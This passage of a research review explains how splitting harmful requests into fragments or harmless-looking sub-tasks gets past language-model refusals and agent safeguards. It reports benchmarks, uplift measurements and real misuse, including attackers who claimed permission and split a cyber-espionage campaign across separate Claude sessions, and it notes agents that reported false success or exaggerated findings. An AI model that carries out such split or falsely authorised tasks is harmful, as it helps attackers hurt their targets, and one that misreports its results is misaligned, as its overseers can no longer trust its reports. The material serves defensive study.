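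More recent models did much better against simple disguises. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested six fixed disguises, including payload splitting, on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Each model faced 46,956 attempts, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Attempts succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%).

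Franco pools the results for the six disguises, so the success rate for payload splitting could be higher than these averages. Each disguise accounts for 7,826 attempts, so even if every success had come from payload splitting, its rate would be only about 1% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The judges checked only the replies that an initial scorer had flagged, so they may have missed a few successes.

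These were single prompts from a fixed template, and an attacker who spreads the fragments over several turns might do better. Yang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded against GPT-4o only 10.86% of the time when all the pieces arrived in one message, about a sixth of the rate for the full conversation. Franco's results are good evidence that the simplest kind of splitting no longer works on these two models, but weaker evidence about Jigsaw Puzzles.

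The experiment in *Divide and Inject* that put fragments of an instruction in separate documents is closer in structure to Jigsaw Puzzles. Text in the first document encouraged the agent to keep related information, and a cue in the last prompted it to combine the fragments, much as the first and last messages do in that attack. GPT-4.1 followed the rebuilt instruction 70% of the time with less filler and 59% with more, while GPT-5.6-Luna never followed it.

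## Harmless questions whose answers are combined outside the model

In a decomposition attack, the attacker assembles the forbidden answer from several replies after they have left the company's servers. No single reply contains that answer, whereas the final reply in a fragmentation attack does.

### Three steps

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) give the simplest formal account in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*). An attacker starts with a task $X$ that the target model would refuse.

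1. A decomposer $D$ turns the task into smaller ones: $\{X_1, \ldots, X_n\} = D(X)$.
2. The target model $T$ answers each of them separately: $Y_i = T(X_i)$.
3. A composer $C$ combines the answers into a final one: $Y = C(Y_1, \ldots, Y_n)$.

The decomposer and the composer both have access to the original task, and either can be a person or a model. The target model never receives $X$. If each question goes to a new session, the target model also has no conversation history, so every $X_i$ has to make sense by itself.

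Suppose a customer wants to copy a restaurant's house sauce. In separate chats, they ask the restaurant's chatbot whether the sauce is safe for someone with a fish allergy, whether someone with coeliac disease can eat it, and how much salt a serving contains. The chatbot replies that the sauce contains fish, that it contains barley, and that a serving has half a gram of salt. The owner's only rule was never to reveal the recipe, and no single reply reveals it. A customer who cooks might still work out that the sauce contains anchovies and malt vinegar, and roughly how salty to make it.

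*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls harmless questions whose answers are combined outside the model "mosaic prompts". It describes a forbidden text as a set of permitted pieces plus a structure that joins them. A filter can check each piece, but if the pieces come from separate sessions, it has no access to the other pieces or the structure. Isaac Asimov had noticed a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform an innocent step towards a poisoning. The attacker must already know how the pieces fit together, so decomposition is most useful to someone who has that knowledge but lacks some of the pieces.

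Keeping the sessions separate may matter as much as splitting the task. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested 75 cybersecurity requests on eight models, first directly and then as a series of steps within one conversation. The models complied with 74.2% of the direct requests but only 57.2% of the split ones, and compliance fell for six of the eight models. Among the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to something earlier in the conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The conversation history apparently made the models more likely to refuse even harmless requests, for which compliance fell from 199 to 180 out of 200.

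### How much the answers give away

A judge that looks for forbidden replies would find none in the sauce conversations and would score the attack as a failure. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how far the replies move the attacker towards the right answer. Let $p_0$ be the probability the attacker gives to the right answer before asking anything, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

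$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If the customer initially thinks four secret ingredients are equally likely, $p_0$ is 0.25. If the chatbot's answers make them 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln(0.9/0.25)$, or about 1.15. Multiplying by $p_1$ stops trivial gains from counting for too much. Going from 10% to 90% sure scores 100 times as much as going from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the logarithm alone would score them the same because both are ninefold increases.

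The researchers tried this on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They kept biology and chemistry questions that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter the target model's inputs and outputs. A small model wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, the jailbreak in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt.

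| Attacker's model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the filter less often. With Mistral on chemistry questions, the filter flagged an average of 0.30 interactions per decomposition attack and 2.07 per PAIR attack, out of about six. A PAIR attack requires the whole question to pass the filter and get a clear answer, while someone using decomposition learns a little from every reply.

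The choice of questions weakens this result. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly, and that splitting the questions made the answers less accurate. The added filter may therefore have been the main obstacle in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, and an attacker facing a model without one would often have gotten more accurate answers by asking directly.

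### The cost to honest customers

Could a shop limit what its chatbot gives away? Glukhov and colleagues define a standard they call information censorship, under which the expected leakage must stay below a limit $\epsilon$ whatever the attacker already believes and whatever they ask. They also describe a simple safeguard that meets it. The safeguard passes on the model's real answer with probability

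$$t = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{I_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns something empty. Here $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak.

If answering the most revealing question about the sauce would leak 0.5, and the owner will tolerate 0.1, the chatbot can answer one time in five. These limits add up over several questions when the answers are independent of one another, given what the customer already believes, so ten questions could leak up to 1.0. To keep the total at 0.1, the owner would have to cut the limit to 0.01 per answer, and the chatbot could then answer only one time in 50.

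Honest customers lose exactly as much information as the copycat. Someone with a fish allergy also gets an answer only one time in 50, because the safeguard can't distinguish them from the copycat. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off for any safeguard that meets the standard. An honest user can still learn a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from the forbidden knowledge. The safeguard could still answer questions about opening hours, but the allergic customer wants the same fact as the copycat.

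The proof applies to safeguards that guarantee a limit against every possible attacker. To give that guarantee, the owner would also need to know which beliefs attackers might start with. A safeguard that catches most attackers could burden honest users much less, but it would not guarantee a limit.

### A weak model with a strong consultant

Jones and colleagues studied how an attacker could give a weak but compliant model some of the work of writing the questions and combining the answers, and use a strong model for the difficult but harmless parts of the task.

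In their manual version, a person decides where to divide the task. In the automated version, the weak model generates a few harmless tasks that resemble the forbidden one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. For instance, the copycat's assistant might ask for the recipes of three ordinary sauces and use them as a guide to the secret one.

The researchers tested the manual version on 300 cases in which the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model they used, never succeeded alone, because it refused. The table shows how five weak models did alone and with help from Claude 3 Opus. The "alone" figure is the better result from either asking the weak model directly or having it do every step of the divided task.

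| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Jones and colleagues emphasise the result for Llama 2 70B, by far the largest gain. Mixtral gained only six points, and it gained nothing when it worked with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model than Opus. In a test of the automated version on 130 other coding tasks, help from Opus raised Mixtral's success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%.

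Claude 3 Opus wrote the test cases and GPT-4 judged the results, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The tasks are also dated, since Brown and colleagues report that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did not refuse the paper's example tasks. An attacker would then have no reason to divide them.

### Why uplift is the right measure

The combination with the highest success rate in that table is Mistral 7B with Opus, but half of its success would have happened without Opus. To find out how much a strong model helps an attacker, one has to subtract what the attacker could do anyway. Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks $T$ (here $T$ stands for the tasks, not the target model) as

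$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly.

Most jailbreak tests can't measure how much an attacker gains by combining harmless answers, because their tasks are too easy. Brown and colleagues gave a range of models the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, along with a simple jailbreak, and most of the models scored above 80%. Someone who can get an answer from a small free model gains very little by extracting the same answer from a frontier model.

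Brown and colleagues conclude that a fair test needs tasks that meet three conditions. The weak model must be unable to do them alone, or there is no room for improvement. The strong model must refuse them, since otherwise the attacker could ask it directly. A strong model without safety training must be able to do them, because the strong model can't pass on an ability it lacks.

In *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, Srivastav and Zhang (2025) gave one model three roles: splitting a harmful request into questions, answering them, and combining the answers. They used the same model for every role to rule out a less careful model as the reason the attack succeeded. They ran all 520 AdvBench requests on six models, with another model as judge. Direct requests succeeded between 4% and 26% of the time, and the three-role method between 78% and 95%. The method beat four other jailbreaks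 on five of the models and tied with one of those jailbreaks on the sixth.

These success rates are high, but they don't measure uplift. A model gets no new information by querying itself, so the rates reflect how readily each model answered, not how much a stronger one could add. The method also mixes decomposition with ordinary jailbreaking. The combining model receives the original request and writes the forbidden answer, so a guardrail on its output would have the same chance to block that answer as in a fragmentation attack.

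### Questions that models refuse

To build the Benchmark for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a test that meets their three conditions, Brown and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into harder and more harmful ones. They kept a question if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused to answer it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the candidates met these criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions.

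In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions and combined the answers. Every method had the same limit on calls to the target model. The researchers also tested an improved version of decomposition. They trained the small model to write better sub-questions, using only harmless examples, and let it ask more of them. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

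| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
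| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Decomposition beat the jailbreaks most clearly on GPT-5, the model that resisted them best. On the models that refused least, the jailbreaks did slightly better. With only 50 questions, gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap on GPT-5 is much too large to dismiss.

The scores overstate how much the attacker gained, because guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. When Qwen was used for every role, it scored 28% to 33%, so consulting GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points. The gain seems to have come from GPT-5's knowledge rather than the extra steps, since splitting the questions did little for Qwen alone and reduced accuracy on questions that a model would answer directly.

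GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so a small model is evidently not very good at writing sub-questions that seem harmless. An attacker with a better decomposer might do considerably better.

But an attacker with a better open model might also need less help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the same biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. (A Qwen3 model was one of the three whose agreement defined the right answers, which may have inflated its score.) Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but it had refused many of the questions when asked directly, and an attacker could remove those refusals with further training. As open models improve, the benchmark will need harder questions to detect any uplift.

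Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. Decomposition helped with these too, but less than in biology, partly because the target models refused fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with. Fifteen questions are too few to support many further conclusions. The researchers built the benchmark mainly to test safeguards that link a user's separate sessions.

### Divide, Consult, Conquer

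In those experiments, the weak model generally planned its questions before it had any answers. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) had the weak model ask questions as it worked. A small open model without refusal training (the orchestrator) worked on a task, consulted a frontier model in a fresh session each time it needed help, tried out the answer, and carried on. The researchers call this "capability laundering".

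Their cybersecurity experiment used two agent benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench, with 43 usable tasks in each. They counted a task as an "uplift candidate" only if the frontier model solved it when asked directly, the same model refused it after the researchers added a stricter safety prompt, and the orchestrator failed it three times without a consultant.

For the last check, the orchestrator had the same software as in the real test, which kept notes for it and repaired badly formed commands. The researchers call this software the harness. Without this control, any improvement from the harness would have looked like help from the consultant.

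The next table shows how many candidates each orchestrator solved when it could query GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, again with up to three attempts.

| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
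| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The denominators differ because each pair of models has its own set of candidates, so Gemma-4-31B's 7 of 9 with Opus doesn't show that Opus was the better consultant. Many of the denominators are also tiny.

Most of the variation came from the orchestrator. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without a consultant, but only Gemma made much use of one. On one task, Gemma succeeded after three consultations, while Muse-Glimmer consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in three attempts and failed each time. Muse-Glimmer repeatedly prompted the consultant to read files that existed only on Muse-Glimmer's side.

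The cybersecurity refusals came from the prompt the researchers had added. Without it, and with the company's normal safeguards in place, GPT-5.5 or Opus had solved every candidate task outright, so a real attacker would not have needed to split any of them. The experiment is better evidence about what would happen if companies adopted a stricter refusal policy. An attacker with a good orchestrator could apparently recover a substantial share of what that policy withheld.

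Some of the successes may also be due to luck. The researchers chose tasks that an orchestrator had failed three times, then gave it three new attempts with a consultant. It might have solved a few of them on the new attempts even without the consultant. Muse-Glimmer's result of 0 of 22 suggests that this was rare on BountyBench, at least for that model.

In the biology test, the companies' safeguards blocked most direct requests, so the researchers could not establish what the frontier models could do. Instead, Grok-4.3 marked written answers out of 100, using a scheme from a human expert. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the harness, and 83.1 with either GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 as its consultant. Direct requests to GPT-5.5 scored about zero.

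The consultant added 7.8 points of the 20.8-point rise from 62.3 to 83.1, though the paper's abstract attributes the whole rise to consultation. The other 13.0 points came from the harness, which in this test included information about the marking scheme. The consultant's contribution was largest where the questions overlapped with ordinary science, and close to zero in one area where they tended to reveal their purpose. Russinovich and colleagues caution that a higher mark for a written answer may not mean that anyone could do more in the real world.

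### Could the asker just look it up?

If the facts an attacker needs are already public, a model that repeats them one at a time may give the attacker little extra help.

Both measures can take this into account. If the label has already made the customer 80% sure about the anchovies, and the chatbot's answers raise that to 90%, the leakage is about 0.11, roughly a tenth of the leakage for the customer who started at 25%. Similarly, uplift over a weak model with a search engine could be much smaller than uplift over a weak model alone.

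The objection is largely right for older tests. Brown and colleagues argue that web searches and unrestricted open models are enough to complete most tasks in existing safety benchmarks. This is another reason not to treat a high success rate on AdvBench as a measure of danger.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, accept part of the objection in their theory. They compare the risk from a real model's combined answers, $R$, with the risk $R^*$ if the answers had come from an ideal model that perfectly matched its training data. For $k$ questions, they prove that

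$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the real model falls short of the ideal one on questions of this kind. If the training data doesn't contain the scattered facts, $R^*$ is low, and a model that closely matches the data can't be much more dangerous. If the facts are there, a better model comes closer to delivering them. The bound may not be tight enough to be useful in practice, though. With eight questions, a $\Delta$ of only 0.01 already allows a difference of 20 percentage points, and $\Delta$ for a long answer could be far larger.

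One experiment suggests that the choice of model matters even when the questions stay the same. For 600 harmful objectives, it used one fixed model to write the sub-questions and combine the answers, and changed only the model that answered. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, judges often found the combined result more useful when a larger model had supplied the answers. Across all the models, about 90% of the sub-questions drew no refusal. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of them, but its partial answers often still contained something the combining model could use. The experiment did not include answers from a search engine, so it can't show how much better any of these models was than searching.

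The objection is weaker when the attacker needs work done. In the coding tests, the strong model wrote code for a particular problem, and in Russinovich and colleagues' experiment the consultant could also test its code before replying. A web page is unlikely to contain code written for the attacker's problem, test that code, or explain why a particular attempt failed.

In the biology tests by Brown and colleagues and by Russinovich and colleagues, the model without a consultant had to rely on what it already knew, so an ordinary search might have provided some of the measured improvement.

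## Tasks split among the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a file system, a database or an email account. An attacker can split a task into actions for an agent, much as they might split a question among several chats. The results stay in files, logs and accounts, where the agent can use them later, so the attacker may not have to combine them.

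### A spreadsheet in place of a conversation

Suppose the sauce shop also has an agent that orders ingredients. It can read past orders, keep spreadsheets and send email, and the owner has told it never to reveal the house sauce recipe. An employee who wants the recipe asks the agent to put last month's orders for the sauce into a spreadsheet. The next day, in a new session, they ask it to add the number of bottles the kitchen filled. On the third day they ask for the amount of each ingredient per bottle, and on the fourth they ask the agent to email the spreadsheet to an outside address.

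An accountant might make the same four requests, but by the fourth day the spreadsheet contains a rough version of the recipe. The last request mentions only a file and an address, and the agent replies only that it has sent the email, so neither an output filter nor a safeguard that read that whole conversation would find the recipe. The spreadsheet holds the pieces between requests, as the conversation history does in an attack like Jigsaw Puzzles.

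*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent systems rarely track who wrote a stored file and why, or pass that information to the safety check.

Researchers call this kind of history provenance. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safeguard for agents has to establish both who authorised an action and where the data in it came from. The employee may have permission to read past orders and to send email, but neither permission covers sending the order data outside the shop. The paper's safeguard checks both points before an action goes ahead. In tests, it denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. It could also lose track of data that had changed form.

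There is little evidence yet on how well agent systems keep such records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on the subject and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of provenance. Few of the systems it reviewed protected their records from tampering.

### DecompBench

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how agents respond to split tasks. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft, invoice fraud and tampering with audit records. The tasks take place in a simulated workplace that runs real software for code, databases, files and chat. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps that depend on one another, and used language models to help turn the templates into full tasks.

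GPT-4o then split each task into three to nine sub-tasks, with a mean of six. To check that each sub-task looked harmless on its own, the researchers gave all 1,522 to three guardrail models, without the original task or the neighbouring sub-tasks. Each guardrail labelled about 97% of them benign. One person labelled a random sample of 150 sub-tasks and agreed with the guardrails on 95% to 99% of them.

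"Benign" here describes how a sub-task reads, since GPT-4o had instructions to hide the purpose. With about six sub-tasks per task, the remaining 3% could leave up to a fifth of the tasks with a sub-task that a guardrail would flag.

The researchers gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then split into sub-tasks. When a task was split, they cleared the conversation after every sub-task, as if each request had come from a different account, so only changes to the simulated workplace carried over. They counted a task as refused if the agent refused any part of it, and as successful only if the agent met every condition for completing it.

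| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Refusals fell sharply for every agent except Qwen3-Coder, which refused few of the tasks even when they were whole. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark that spreads harmful tasks over several turns. Refusals fell less there, for example from 46% to 24% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers suggest that the pieces in MT-AgentRisk reveal more of the harmful task because its tasks came from collections not designed for splitting.

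Splitting seems to have made the tasks easier to complete as well as less likely to be refused. GPT-5-mini completed 68% of the split tasks but none of the whole ones, including the 12% or so that it didn't refuse. For the split tasks, GPT-4o had in effect already done the planning.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of them but couldn't complete any either, so an attacker evidently couldn't hand these tasks to a weak, compliant model. The researchers didn't test that model on the split tasks. It might have completed some of those, so it is unclear how much an attacker gains from using a stronger agent.

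GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller models from the same companies. Extra refusals account for about half of the gap between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5-mini, and a third of the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues blame overthinking for the larger models' failures. They ran the larger models only once, though the smaller ones varied little between runs.

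For all seven agents, most failures on split tasks were mistakes rather than refusals. In one case, GPT-5-mini misread a message from a simulated employee, passed the wrong value to every later step, and reported success throughout. An attacker who clears the conversation between steps also removes context that might have helped the agent notice such an error.

### FragBench

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark on 24 campaigns from published reports of cyber incidents. In 13 of these, there was direct evidence that the attackers had used language models. The evidence was weaker in five, and in the other six nobody had confirmed that a language model was involved.

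The researchers reconstructed part of each campaign as a single request, and Claude Opus divided it into 4 to 16 fragments. A second researcher checked the result against the original report. The goals come from real incidents, but the division into fragments is mostly the researchers' own.

Each fragment went to a separate session, and files carried information from one to the next. An agent ran the fragments in a sandbox (an isolated system with mock targets). The researchers kept a set only if the fragments together achieved the campaign's goal and a safety judge accepted each one individually. That judge does little better than chance on the finished dataset, but only because of this selection.

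They then trained seven classifiers to pick out malicious actions from records of many sessions. Four of the classifiers used a graph that linked actions with something in common, such as a session, a file or a web address. Each classifier received an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious actions caught. Across all campaigns combined, the classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1, and the graph-based ones scored highest.

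Results varied much more across individual campaigns. The best classifier scored 0.81 on two of them and 0.06 on another. Unless it missed nearly all the malicious actions in that campaign, a score of 0.06 means roughly 30 false alarms for every correct one. The campaign had few malicious actions, and Mehta and colleagues tested each campaign against the full set of harmless actions, so even a low rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than correct ones. A real service would have the same problem, because attacks make up a tiny share of its users' actions.

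The harmless sessions may also have made detection too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the records of those sessions, while the malicious records came from real agent runs. The researchers matched the two sets on length and several other features, but acknowledge that differences may remain. A classifier could have learned to tell invented records from real ones, which would not help it detect attacks.

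### Attackers' own logs

Benchmarks can't establish how often real attackers split their tasks. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers who had used coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

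Cisco Talos found that most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no elaborate disguises. Some attackers said they owned the equipment they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. One attacker saved a claim of permission in the model's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

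Cisco Talos lists splitting work across sessions and files as a further method, and an effective one. It gives no percentages, but at least six of its case studies include a claim about permission or ownership. Splitting is the main method in only one, a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and worded the instructions neutrally. The researchers found little or no sign that the models objected. (The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* could leave readers thinking that splitting was the usual method.)

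Claiming to have permission didn't always work. Some models asked for written authorisation, and one agreed to confirm certain flaws but refused to change anything on a live system. Another built the basic tools for an attacker's project before it began to object. One attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to one without safety training, which did the work without any need to split it.

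Splitting is probably more common than it appears in these logs. Attackers who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than average, and careful attackers have more reason to divide their work. A claim of permission is also easy to find in a log, while a split task may look like a series of ordinary requests, especially if some of them are on another machine.

### An espionage campaign in small tasks

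Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation that used both methods. In September 2025, the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

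The attackers built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The framework tracked progress and combined the results from different sessions, so no instance had to be given the whole plan.

The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's full report says that "the key was role-play" in persuading Claude to take part, while the company's shorter summary gives the false claim and the small tasks equal weight. Neither document estimates how far the attackers would have got with only one of these tactics.

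The two methods probably worked better together. Suppose the sauce shop's employee says that the owner wants the figures for the accountant. The claim gives the agent a reason to help, and spreading the requests over four days hides the evidence that might make the agent doubt the claim. Security testers do many of the espionage campaign's tasks every day, such as scanning a network for weaknesses. Whether these tasks are acceptable depends on permission, which Claude had no way to check.

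Splitting the work didn't hide its scale. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that didn't work.

Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group used a lead agent to divide the work among sub-agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so that each session could continue from the last. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't indicate how common this is in ordinary misuse. Dividing the work isn't necessarily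 an attempt to avoid refusals, since developers often split large software projects among agents in the same way to finish them faster.

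## Why refusal training misses the parts

Fragmentation and decomposition both get past refusal training, but only fragmentation shows a fault in it. If a customer scatters the sauce question through a message, the chatbot still receives the whole request and should refuse it. In decomposition, the customer asks separate questions about celery, vegans and vinegar, none of which the chatbot should refuse to answer.

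Extra training seems unlikely to teach a model anything useful about the separate questions. The celery question is the kind its owner wants it to answer, and nearly all the sub-tasks in DecompBench also looked benign on their own.

Fragmentation needs another explanation, because the model has to recover the forbidden request in order to answer it.

### Abilities that refusal training doesn't cover

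The usual explanation is still the one given in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model learns language from a large and varied collection of text, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. As a result, it can follow instructions in some unusual forms that its refusal training doesn't cover. *Jailbroken* calls this mismatched generalisation. Its main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-4 answered some requests in Base64 that it refused in English. The paper lists payload splitting as another example.

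They distinguish this from competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by demanding a reply that opens with agreement. Jigsaw Puzzles splits the question and prescribes how the reply opens, so it seems to exploit both weaknesses. That may be why the splitting mattered most on GPT-4o and the rules mattered most on GPT-4.

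Wei and colleagues tested an automated form of payload splitting on 32 harmful requests, most of them taken or adapted from the companies' own safety tests, and sorted the replies by hand.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Claude v1.3 | 59% | 25% | 16% |

GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when asked directly, and Claude answered none. Splitting did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, apparently because it couldn't follow such complicated prompts. The smaller model also failed on harmless requests in the same form.

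GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here only because it was less able. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, since each new ability gives users another way to make a forbidden request. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter must be able to decode Base64 to flag a request written in it.

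The theory is difficult to test from outside the company that trained the model. Researchers rarely know what the refusal examples contained, so they tend to infer a gap in the training from the success of an attack, which is close to circular. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Their best evidence may be Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained to resist role play. It refused every harmful request framed as role play, and even a harmless one, but remained vulnerable to other attacks, so training against one form of attack evidently did little to protect it from the rest.

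*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes another test: combining attacks that a model resists one at a time, on the reasoning that a combination is less like anything in the refusal examples. Combinations can be more effective. In Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-4, prescribing the response's opening succeeded 22% of the time, banning the usual phrases of refusal 25%, and Base64 34%, while all three together succeeded 56% of the time. But the opening and the ban work through competing objectives, so the increase could come from added pressure to comply rather than from a less familiar prompt.

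### Same meaning, different form

Broomfield and colleagues proposed a stricter idea, structural safety generalisation, which outsiders can check without knowing anything about the training data. A safe response to one form of a request should guarantee a safe response to any other form with the same meaning. Suppose $M$ turns a whole request $x$ into a split version $M(x)$ that asks for the same thing. The standard then requires

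$$\text{safe response to } x \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe response to } M(x)$$

and the same in the other direction. A chatbot that refuses the plain sauce question but answers it in fragments has failed, whatever the reason.

The standard is useful only alongside a measure of how often a model responds safely, since a chatbot that never refused anything would pass. It also doesn't apply to decomposition, because the celery question does not mean the same as the recipe question.

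To test models against the standard, the researchers sent each of their AdvBench-based harmful requests both as a single message and in pieces over several turns, with almost identical text. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 21.0% of the time in one turn and 24.1% over several.

Individual models show larger differences. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns, 8.3% worked only in a single turn, and the other half worked both ways. The model's replies were partly random, so some requests would have succeeded in only one form by luck, but luck alone should not favour one form so heavily. The sample was probably small, though. The margins of error for Opus imply roughly 40 to 100 attempts in each condition, and most failed.

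On some models, splitting made the attack less successful. The next table covers the tests in which the researchers asked for the answer in a simple cipher or in Welsh.

| Model | Cipher, one turn | Cipher, several turns | Welsh, one turn | Welsh, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 48% | 58% | 4% |

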